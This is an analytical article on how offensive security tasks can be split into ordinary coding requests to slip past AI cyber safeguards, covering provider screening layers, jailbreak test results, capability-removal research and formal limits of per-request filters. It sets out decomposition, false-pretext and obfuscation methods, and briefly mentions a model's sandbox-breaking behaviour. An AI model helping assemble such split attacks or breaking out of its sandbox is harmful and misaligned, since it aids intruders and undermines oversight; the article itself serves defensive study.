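# Splitting offensive security work into ordinary coding requests, and what it means for AI safeguards

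## How software flaws become exploits, and how AI providers screen requests

Companies that sell access to AI models for programming try to keep those models from helping people break into computers, mainly by screening. Other software checks what a user asks for, and often what the model answers, and stops exchanges that look dangerous. One way around screening is decomposition, in which a person divides a task that the model would refuse into parts that each look acceptable, asks for the parts, and combines the answers. Attacks on software are a natural candidate for this because much of the work behind them is reading code, tracing crashes and writing small test programs, which programmers ask AI models to do every day.

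How well splitting offensive work into ordinary requests succeeds depends partly on how attacks come about and partly on what a provider checks between the request and the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described in some detail its checks for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Its test reports on the model also give a fair picture of how a software flaw becomes an attack.

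### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something its owner does not intend. People find vulnerabilities by reading source code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs until one makes it crash. The crash may have a harmless cause. But if the program read or wrote memory it should not have accessed, an outsider who controls the input may be able to control what the program does next.

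So someone has to trace the crash back to the faulty code, work out which inputs cause it, and reproduce it on demand. The result is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real, short of a usable attack. Developers use it to check that they are fixing the right flaw and, afterwards, that the fix works.

The developers can then write a patch and send it to users, or someone can write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain an effect such as access or control. Even after a patch is released, users who have not installed it remain open to attack. Anthropic points out in its guide to Fable 5's cyber safeguards that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch itself. Professional testers also write exploits, with the owner's permission, to find out how much damage a flaw would allow.

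Turning a proof of concept into an exploit is usually the hard part, and AI models differ far more there than in the earlier steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its twin, Claude Mythos 5, includes tests of both stages. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known weakness in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 completed 83.8% of 1,507 tasks at the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, completed 78.1%. Another test starts roughly where CyberGym ends. The model gets a collection of crashes in Firefox 147, in 50 categories, and has to sort through them, pick a promising one and build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%, and often gained only partial control of the program.

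Anthropic ran these tests with the safeguards off, and the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success there is not a working attack on a real user's browser. The Firefox result is still good evidence of where the difficulty lies. ExploitBench, a third test in the same document, divides the progression from a first crash to full control into 16 measurable steps, which gives some idea of how much work an exploit can involve.

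An exploit commonly gives an intruder a foothold on one machine. (A stolen password does the same, with no exploit at all.) What follows has its own vocabulary:

- Privilege escalation means moving from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's.
- Lateral movement means going from the first machine to others on the same network.
- Persistence means keeping access after the owner restarts a machine or changes a password.
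- Command and control is the channel through which the intruder steers the machines.
- Exfiltration is the copying of data to somewhere the owner does not control.

AI models can now carry out some of these steps in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds small simulated company networks in which a model has to link such steps. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 got through one of these networks from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. No defenders were responding, and the model started with a foothold in the network.

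### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strict screening for cybersecurity and biology. It lifted the cyber screening for Mythos 5, which went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. Fable 5 has been on general sale since its launch, except during a suspension in June 2026.

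Fable 5 therefore also has the exploit-writing skill shown in the Firefox test. Anthropic added checks to the model it had instead of training a safer one for the public, so how much of that skill the public can use depends on those checks.

### The layers a request passes through

The innermost layer is the model's own training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that some of the defences consist of training the model to decline dangerous requests, so the refusal comes from the model itself as it answers.

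Automated checks screen the model's traffic in two stages. First, a probe screens all of it. As a neural network processes text, it produces long series of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small detector that looks for telltale patterns in them. It responds to how the model represents a request internally, which may differ from the request's wording. Flagged exchanges go to a classifier, a separate AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block the exchange. The classifier is slower and more expensive to run, so it checks only the flagged traffic.

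To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules on cyber use, altered them to resemble the evasions it worried about most, and added attacks generated by its automated testing systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own with tools. The classifier can flag a user's request, and it can also flag the model's reply if the model starts to produce something harmful in response to a question that looked innocent.

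Anthropic describes Fable's classifier as applying to conversations, not just to single messages. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench against Fable's safeguards, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. So the screening follows a task as it develops, at least within one conversation.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's apps, it passes automatically to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice saying so. Developers who use Fable 5 through its programming interface get a refusal that includes a category, unless they have opted in to the same rerouting. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Opus 4.8's own checks block ransomware writing and similar work outright, and by default they also block exploitation work that has a legitimate defensive use.

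Anthropic reroutes dangerous requests to limit uplift, which is what a person can do with a given model beyond what they could do with their other tools. Opus 4.8 was already public, so if every dangerous request to Fable 5 is rerouted to it, Fable 5 adds nothing for an attacker. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, but this conclusion depends on the classifiers having fired consistently across its cyber tests. Fable 5 itself answers any request that does not trigger them.

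Anthropic also checks requests after the fact by looking for patterns of misuse in stored traffic. With Fable 5, it began to require that all traffic on models of this class be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it does this partly to defend against attacks that operate across many requests. It logs every time an employee looks at the data and deletes nearly all of it after 30 days.

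The last layer, verified access, relaxes the other layers' restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered it in three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers malware analysis and the validation of vulnerabilities. It is open to individuals, who may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's consent. Only organisations can get it, for up to 75 people, and they must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a testing accreditation. Specialized Access is for those who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Every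 tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

### The four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5's return in July 2026, Anthropic published the rules its classifiers enforce, which sort cyber work into four categories. Two of these are labelled dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
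|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing, improving or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; command and control; exfiltration of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development; penetration testing; privilege escalation and lateral movement; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
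| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

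Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin, meaning that a classifier blocks some probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the things in the top row, but it prohibits them because attackers gain much more from them than defenders do. Its reasoning for high-risk dual use is different. Exploit development is part of security professionals' daily work, and Anthropic distinguishes legitimate cases from harmful ones by who is doing the work and under what authority. The code doesn't contain that information, and a classifier that processes only the exchange has no good way to establish it, so Fable 5 blocks the whole category.

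Debugging and secure coding, by contrast, are in the bottom row, since a programming assistant that refused to help with them would be of little use. But turning a flaw into an exploit involves debugging. The policy allows someone to ask why a program crashes on a certain input, whatever they mean to do with the answer, but blocks a request for an exploit built on the same crash. Finding the vulnerability falls between the two. It can be low-risk or high-risk depending on whether other models could have found it too, so the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

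The list describes what Anthropic intends, but the classifiers do not always match it. For example, the list treats reverse engineering malware as benign use, yet an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned unverified users that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. The same page told all users they could use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code.

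### What changed in Fable 5.2

Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September 2026 and with 5.2 in November, but kept the same basic arrangement through both updates. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with the strong safeguards on Fable. The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation.

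Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could come from a more accurate classifier or a more lenient one, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Anthropic's statement on robustness points to a more accurate classifier.

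Anthropic still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although it has since released stronger Opus models and now sends blocked biology requests to one of them, Opus 5. A likely reason is that Opus 5 would give users much of the exploit-writing ability that the block is meant to withhold. In Anthropic's September test results, Opus 5 produced full working exploits in 52.4% of trials on the Firefox test, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8.

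The rules on stored data have loosened slightly for large customers. Thirty-day retention is still the default, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned system that runs automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Verified access has changed more. In June 2026, Anthropic directed security professionals blocked by Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 for cyber work. Now any organisation or individual can apply for Mythos 5.2, subject to the limits of their tier.

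### Decomposition, false pretexts and obfuscation

A request-level safeguard judges one request, or one request and its answer, without the user's wider history. Users can exploit that limit through decomposition, which means splitting a forbidden task into parts and sending them separately. The safeguard then has to judge each part alone, and each may be something that Anthropic lists as benign. The harm comes from combining the parts, which happens only on the user's side.

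People sometimes confuse decomposition, which splits a task into ordinary requests, with two other ways of getting past a screen. One is the false pretext, in which someone openly asks for an exploit but lies about its purpose, for example by claiming to be a tester with the owner's permission. The request reveals the whole task, and the screening fails because the false claim is believed. The other is obfuscation, in which the user asks for the forbidden thing but disguises the wording so that a filter will not recognise it. Decomposition requires neither lying nor disguise, since every request can be in plain language and the code it asks for can be exactly what it appears to be. People may mix the methods, and someone who splits up a task may well also lie about what the pieces are for.

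The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Identity checks partly address false pretexts, because the provider relies on documents instead of the user's word. A probe on the model's activations may help with obfuscation, because the model has to make sense of a disguised request to answer it. Neither remedy seems likely to do much about a plain request for ordinary debugging from someone who has made no claims. To address that, a provider would need stateful monitoring, which means judging a user's requests together across a conversation, several sessions or an account. Fable's classifier does some of this within a conversation, and Anthropic could use its 30-day store of traffic to do it more widely.

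Anthropic's published tests of its screens provide only indirect evidence about decomposition. Most were designed to measure resistance to jailbreaks, meaning unusual prompting that gets a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, one outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and after about two more days it could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task done. Both testers used requests that were recognisably for offensive work and tried to get them past the screen.

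A public competition came closer to testing split tasks. It used Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable's, and entrants could send several prompts and use other AI models as helpers. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. But Anthropic required the model under test to do all of the key intellectual work. That rule is sensible for measuring how much of the model's skill gets past the safeguards, but it excludes an entrant who plans the attack unaided, asks the model only for routine pieces and assembles them by hand.

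## Tasks that defenders and exploit writers share

People who repair a flaw and people who exploit it start with much the same work. Their needs differ only later, and an invented example helps show where.

### A crash in a file parser

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library that reads image files. A photo viewer uses it, and so does a website that makes thumbnails of uploaded pictures. A user reports that the viewer crashed on a certain picture, and sends the crash log but not the picture, which is private. The maintainer then makes five requests to an AI coding assistant.

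| Request | What the maintainer gains | What an attacker would gain from the same answer | What the attacker would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the crash | The news that the library wrote outside its own memory, so the report is urgent | A way to sort promising crashes from worthless ones | The cause, and a way to set it off at will |
| Review the function that failed | The mistake in the code, and perhaps the same mistake elsewhere | The conditions for the fault, and perhaps a second flaw that nobody has reported | A file that meets those conditions |
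| Write a file that reproduces the fault | Evidence that the flaw is real | A proof of concept | Control over what the program does after the fault |
| Patch the function | A library without the flaw | The flaw's location, for an attacker who did not have it already | Control, as before, and a victim who has not updated |
| Add a regression test, which reruns the bad file whenever the code changes | A warning if the flaw ever comes back | Once the test is public, a ready-made file that crashes old copies | Control, and a victim who has not updated |

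The maintainer has now finished. The attacker has a file that crashes the program, and may already be able to take down the thumbnail website repeatedly by uploading it. Taking over the machine is much harder. The attacker would have to turn the accidental memory error into one they control, get past the defences of modern systems, and get the file to someone who still runs the old version.

*ExploitBench* (2026) divides that work into 16 steps, which fall into five groups. It uses real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with the engine's defences switched on. The first two groups are reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug, which is roughly what the maintainer's requests cover. The remaining three are gaining limited powers inside the engine, then general-purpose powers over memory, then full control.

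One of the paper's research questions is whether models can trigger a bug but not turn it into a weapon. Anthropic's tests suggest that this was true of Claude Opus 4.8 but mostly not of Mythos 5. The right-hand column of the table lists what an attacker still lacks after five ordinary answers, but a strong enough model could supply much of it if the safeguards allowed.

The second request probably deserves the most attention. An attacker who already knows of a flaw learns little from the patch, but a review may turn up a flaw that nobody else knows about. A request for a repair can also contain a request for a review, because a model has to find a mistake before it can fix it. (In a June 2026 test by Amazon, a request to fix code got past a filter.)

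### Reproducing a flaw, and publishing the patch

The usual way to find out whether a reported flaw exists is to run the program on a file made to break it. The third request asks for such a file, which makes it look the most suspicious of the five, but a provider that blocked it would take this test away. Code that looks dangerous is often harmless. For example, a function may copy data without checking its length, while another function has already rejected every file long enough to cause trouble. A human reviewer or an AI model can miss that earlier check when reading the code, but running the program on the file settles whether the flaw exists.

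Not every flaw needs such a file. Anyone who reads the source code can see a password that a programmer left in it.

Publishing the patch helps both sides too. If the maintainer adds a length check to one function, anyone who compares the two versions can infer that the check was missing. Users learn that they should update, and people who maintain similar libraries learn to look for the same mistake. Attackers learn which function to target in copies that have not been updated. They can read the changed lines directly if the software is open source, but otherwise they have to compare the old and new program files, which takes more effort.

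Anthropic nevertheless agrees with the long-held view in the security community that responsible disclosure does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. It adds that the US government has long held this view too. The balance presumably depends on how quickly users install patches compared with how quickly attackers can use those patches to develop exploits, and AI could speed up either.

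How much an answer helps an attacker also depends on when the model gives it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that came to light in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then would have helped an attacker a great deal, since Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it. Finding it today, possibly in identical code, gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it.

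### Judging a request by its technical content

The maintainer's five requests would read the same if an attacker had sent them. A stated purpose does not reliably distinguish a maintainer from an attacker, because anyone can claim one. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, therefore propose that providers ignore the stated purpose and judge only what the request would accomplish. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. The UK AI Security Institute partly funded the research.

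In one example, two requests each ask a model to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them elsewhere and delete the access logs. The requests differ only in their opening words, which convey the user's supposed goal. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. The experts who rated the actions thought they had little defensive value and that legitimate users would rarely ask for them, so there was a fair case for refusing both requests on technical content alone.

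The framework rates each request on five parameters:

- Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack that the model would carry out by complying. It has four levels, from almost nothing to near-full automation.
- Offensive risk is the harm that the attack could do. Raters consider how far it could spread, whether victims would notice and whether they could undo it. The highest of the five levels includes loss of life.
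- Technical complexity is the expertise that the answer displays, from that of a novice to that of someone with ten or more years in the field.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such a request in normal work.

Linder and colleagues illustrate the first parameter with a series of increasingly demanding requests about one private codebase. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally, because the attacker still has to exploit whatever turns up. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds exposed systems on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it has automated nearly the whole attack.

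Other ways of classifying attacks miss some of these differences. In another pair of examples, one request is for a program that starts automatically on a Windows computer, and the other is for one that does so on a Cisco network device. Three standard frameworks put both requests in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as lower in risk, technically easier and quite common among legitimate users, while they rated the Cisco request as uncommon and requiring expert knowledge.

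The group arrived at the five parameters by trial and error. Security experts wrote a collection of harmless, malicious and in-between requests, then labelled them, ignoring any stated intent. They looked for similar requests that plausibly deserved different decisions, changed the definitions to separate them, and dropped any parameter that did not help. The group presents the result as organised expert judgement, not objective measurement. The raters sometimes disagreed, for instance on how much experience it takes to extract data from a certain Windows password file. They found the frequency of legitimate use especially subjective, and the group recommends that providers estimate it from real traffic instead.

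The strictest policy in the paper allows a request only if it is rated low for offensive risk and at least moderate for defensive benefit. That policy could prevent the parser's maintainer from getting help with the crash. A memory error in a library that thousands of programs use might lead to a serious attack, so even a request to explain the crash could be rated high-risk. A policy that gave more weight to how much the model contributes would let the maintainer continue, because an explanation is only a small part of an attack.

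The framework would let a patient attacker continue for the same reason. Its contribution rating considers how much work remains after the model has answered, and a small piece of help always leaves a great deal to do. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may fail to detect decomposition, which they call request segmentation, because it judges each prompt without the conversation or the user's history. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary for general readers, calls safeguards on individual requests necessary but not sufficient.

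The framework lets a provider respond consistently when someone requests a whole task at once, and it makes a false pretext useless. But it doesn't help when someone splits the task into requests that a provider should approve individually, even knowing exactly what each one involves.

### Can a developer remove the skill?

Screening would matter less if the model could not write exploits. A developer could try to prevent it from gaining this ability by leaving the relevant material out of training, or try to remove that knowledge from the model afterwards. But if writing exploits takes the same skills as good programming, the developer could not remove the ability without making the model worse at programming.

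The question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had few controls to begin with. UK and US government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

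Moonshot tried removing security material from the training of its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as it scaled up the later training. It traced the improvement to security content in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

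The company then compared versions on an in-house test of exploit writing. The model gets the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed vulnerability and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual defences on. An attacker working from a public vulnerability report is in a similar position.

A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The old K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So the new training would have added about 57 percentage points, and the removal prevented about a sixth of that gain. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Although Moonshot tried to reduce the skill, the model it released is far better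 at writing exploits than its predecessor.

Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the material Moonshot removed. General coding practice is the obvious candidate, but there are at least two others. The filter may have missed a lot, because a bug report or code comment can teach exploitation even if nobody would label it as security material. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, as Kimi's launch post explains, so the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. A fairer test would be to train a model from scratch without security material, which would be very expensive at this size.

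It is also unclear how much ordinary coding skill was lost when the exploit skill was removed. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. That is good evidence that the removal did no great harm, but neither Constantin nor Maier gives a coding score for the version without the removal, which would be needed to measure the loss.

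Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model had scored 85.7% on the exploit test, so the cut put K3.1 Pro just below a model that people could already use.

### Good coders that were poor exploit writers

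Kimi K3 is evidence that the two skills don't always come together. It ranked third on one widely used index of general ability, first among open models, and led a leaderboard for web programming, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But NIST reported that in a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average, well behind the most cyber-capable American models, which reached 28.5.

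The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the gap. The news site Forkast reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. This is speculation, but if the allegation is true, K3 learned from a model whose safeguards block exploit work, and it might have picked up programming skills without much of the hacking ability.

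The gap didn't last, though. On Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by about 5 points in long coding tasks and by about 48 in exploit writing. A general improvement in careful coding could produce the larger gain without any new knowledge of security, so these figures don't necessarily show that exploit writing is a separate skill. An exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a small gain in reliability has a large effect. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes about 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time.

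### Filtering and unlearning in smaller models

Researchers have more directly tested removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from small models, usually with WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activations as it runs. The method cut one model's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than a point.

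But the test is a poor measure of the ability to write exploits, and some of its questions are not about attacks. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the questions and judged that 20 covered ordinary computing, such as how to change a file's permissions. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still get those right as often as before and have to guess on the rest. If it started at 43.1%, its final score would be about 28%. The model treated with the activation method scored slightly lower, so it may have lost some everyday knowledge too, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

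*SHRED* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget a particular set of texts. The method lowered the WMDP-Cyber score by only 3 to 5 points, and the paper estimates that the texts cover just 10–15% of the test's questions. Methods that lower the score much more do so by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including questions the texts don't cover. That would be a serious drawback for a programming assistant, since the subject includes fixing vulnerabilities.

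A more promising approach separates the knowledge during training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model and steered the text on each sensitive subject, including cybersecurity, towards its own module. Taking out a module removed much of what the model had learned about that subject, and the remaining model did nearly as well on ordinary text and code as one trained on everything. A provider could in principle use one model for everybody and switch on the security module only for verified users.

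But Roland and colleagues used research papers to represent cybersecurity. They trained the module on these papers and measured how well the model could predict the text of such papers. What the model learned from ordinary code stayed in its main part. A model could therefore be bad at predicting security papers and still be very good at tracing a memory error, the skill needed in the parser example. The researchers also warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method where dangerous and useful abilities overlap substantially.

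It also tested partial labelling, which is relevant to Moonshot's filter. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, a model trained without the labelled sensitive text still predicted the unwanted subjects as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. Security lessons scattered through millions of code files would be hard to label completely, so labelling would probably be partial in practice.

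Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to retrain it on the missing material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, which favours keeping the material out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) kept hazardous biology out of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the suppression held up well against retraining on up to 305 million tokens (word fragments).

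Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. Even the larger amount is only about 0.01% of the text the model was originally trained on. On this measure, a small amount of retraining overcame every method they tried.

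Glarou and Jaggi also measured the damage to neighbouring subjects. The model got much worse at medical questions, as intended, and hardly any worse at general ones, but its biology declined more than its general knowledge. Exploit writing's neighbouring subject is programming, and the two are probably closer than medicine and biology. A model can be useful to most people without knowing much about dangerous pathogens, but it is harder to see how one could help the maintainer of the image library without knowing how a badly formed file makes a program write to the wrong part of memory.

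## The theoretical argument that judging requests one at a time must miss some split tasks

If a coding model needs most of the skills used to write exploits, its provider has to decide which requests to answer. The image library's maintainer and an attacker can send identical requests, and a filter that processes only the request has to treat them alike. It can block both, help both, or block at random with the same odds for each. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the two people differ only in what they do with the answer.

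This much is hard to dispute. The premises needed to apply it to real attacks are easier to dispute.

### The argument in symbols

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a compact notation for split tasks. Let h stand for a harmful aim, such as stealing a company's passwords, and H for the set of all such aims. An attacker divides h into k requests, q₁ to qₖ, so that

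q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The sign ∪ combines the requests, ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish", and ⊭ means "is not enough to accomplish". All the requests together are enough to accomplish the aim, but no single request is.

Now take the filter's side. Let mₜ be the message at position t in a conversation, and τₜ₋₁ the record of all the messages before it. P(h | …) is the probability that someone is pursuing h, given the evidence listed after the bar. A message is contextually harmful if

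P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0, but P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) → 1.

The message mₜ alone gives almost no reason to suspect h, but together with the earlier messages it makes h nearly certain. A request-level safeguard has access only to mₜ, so it must rely on the low probability of h given that message alone.

The same reasoning applies to units larger than a single request. Fable's classifier follows a whole conversation, but a user can put the parts of a task in separate conversations. Pramod and colleagues describe a similar case in which a coordinating AI agent gives each part to a different agent. No single agent's record is then enough for h, although the combined records are.

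The argument holds even for a filter with unlimited computing power, because the filter still couldn't tell the attacker from the maintainer when both send the same words. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different limit, which applies to filters that run much faster than the model. They construct models that will follow a harmful instruction hidden inside a slow-to-solve puzzle, which gets past any such filter. A filter with unlimited computing power could solve the puzzle. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and contrived models, and it concerns obfuscation rather than split tasks.

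### The price of blocking a part

A provider can always stop a split task by blocking one of the parts for everybody. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, work out what this costs. Suppose that an attack needs several pieces of code and that ordinary users ask for each of them too. The attacker needs all the pieces, so the defender can choose the one that the fewest ordinary users want. Call the number of legitimate requests for that piece d. The lowest success rate to which the defender can hold the attacker is then

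1 − B/D,

where B is the number of legitimate requests that the defender is prepared to block, on average, and D is the sum of d over all the tasks it wants to prevent. (The rate can't go below zero.) With one task and a d of 20, blocking all 20 legitimate requests stops the attack every time, and blocking ten on average stops it half the time.

The result assumes that the attacker gets one try at each piece and can't get it any other way. It also assumes that the defender knows which pieces each task needs, though real providers mostly don't. Under those assumptions, the result holds even for a defender that remembers every past request, as long as nothing in the history distinguishes the attacker's requests from other people's.

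Sun and colleagues also collected 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of code. To stop all 91 tasks, a defender would have to block 17.5% of those legitimate requests. But that percentage covers only requests that overlap with an attack. If they made up one request in a hundred, the provider would be blocking less than 0.2% of its total traffic. So although a perfect filter is impossible, a good one might block very few legitimate requests or too many to be practical. For exploits, that depends on whether the attack requires any kind of help that is requested less often than debugging.

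Some filters may already be blocking legitimate requests without anyone having measured how many. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) tested a filter that processed only the query. The filter blocked many requests that resembled legitimate ones, but the researchers did not measure how many legitimate requests it would also block.

### Harm as leaked information

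Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *LLM Censorship* (2023), where they call split requests mosaic prompts. They credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea in one of his novels, in which several robots forbidden to harm people each perform an innocent step in a poisoning.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned the idea into a measure of harm. They imagine an attacker who wants the answer to a forbidden question and draws inferences from the answers to many permitted ones. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

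p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

If the attacker starts by guessing among four options and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. If confidence rises ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, the leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

A provider could then try to limit the expected leakage from any one answer to a small amount ε. Over k answers, the total expected leakage is at most kε, plus a term for answers that reveal more together than separately. That term is zero if the answers are independent in a certain technical sense.

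The simplest way to enforce the limit is to return the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak one unit of information, and the provider wants 20 answers to leak no more than one unit in total. Each answer can then leak at most a twentieth of a unit, so the model can answer only 5% of the time. Legitimate users whose questions go through the same mechanism also get only 5% of the usefulness.

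Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all such mechanisms, including cleverer ones that might waste less. Roughly, legitimate users can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers lead the attacker towards harmless conclusions. The image library's maintainer is therefore unlikely to learn much, because both the maintainer and the attacker want to know exactly which input breaks the function.

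These theorems assume that the provider can specify the forbidden questions, what plausible attackers already know and how far any answer would change their beliefs. They also assume a limit on the number of questions, a blank reply that reveals nothing, and a mechanism with no memory of earlier questions, which fits a request-level safeguard well. Nobody can do the calculations that the other assumptions require for a real coding assistant, so the theorems establish that a trade-off exists, but a provider can't use them to work out how steep it is.

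### Harmless parts and less harmful parts

The condition qᵢ ⊭ h requires only that no part accomplish the attacker's final aim, so a part could still accomplish some other aim in H. One of Pramod and colleagues' test conversations ends with an AI agent mailing stolen passwords to an outside address. Much earlier, the agent sends employees an email designed to trick them into revealing those passwords. A filter that saw only that step could reasonably block it. Many of the conversations contain a harmful act several requests before the end, and a monitor that processed only the agent's current message separated harmful conversations from harmless ones fairly well.

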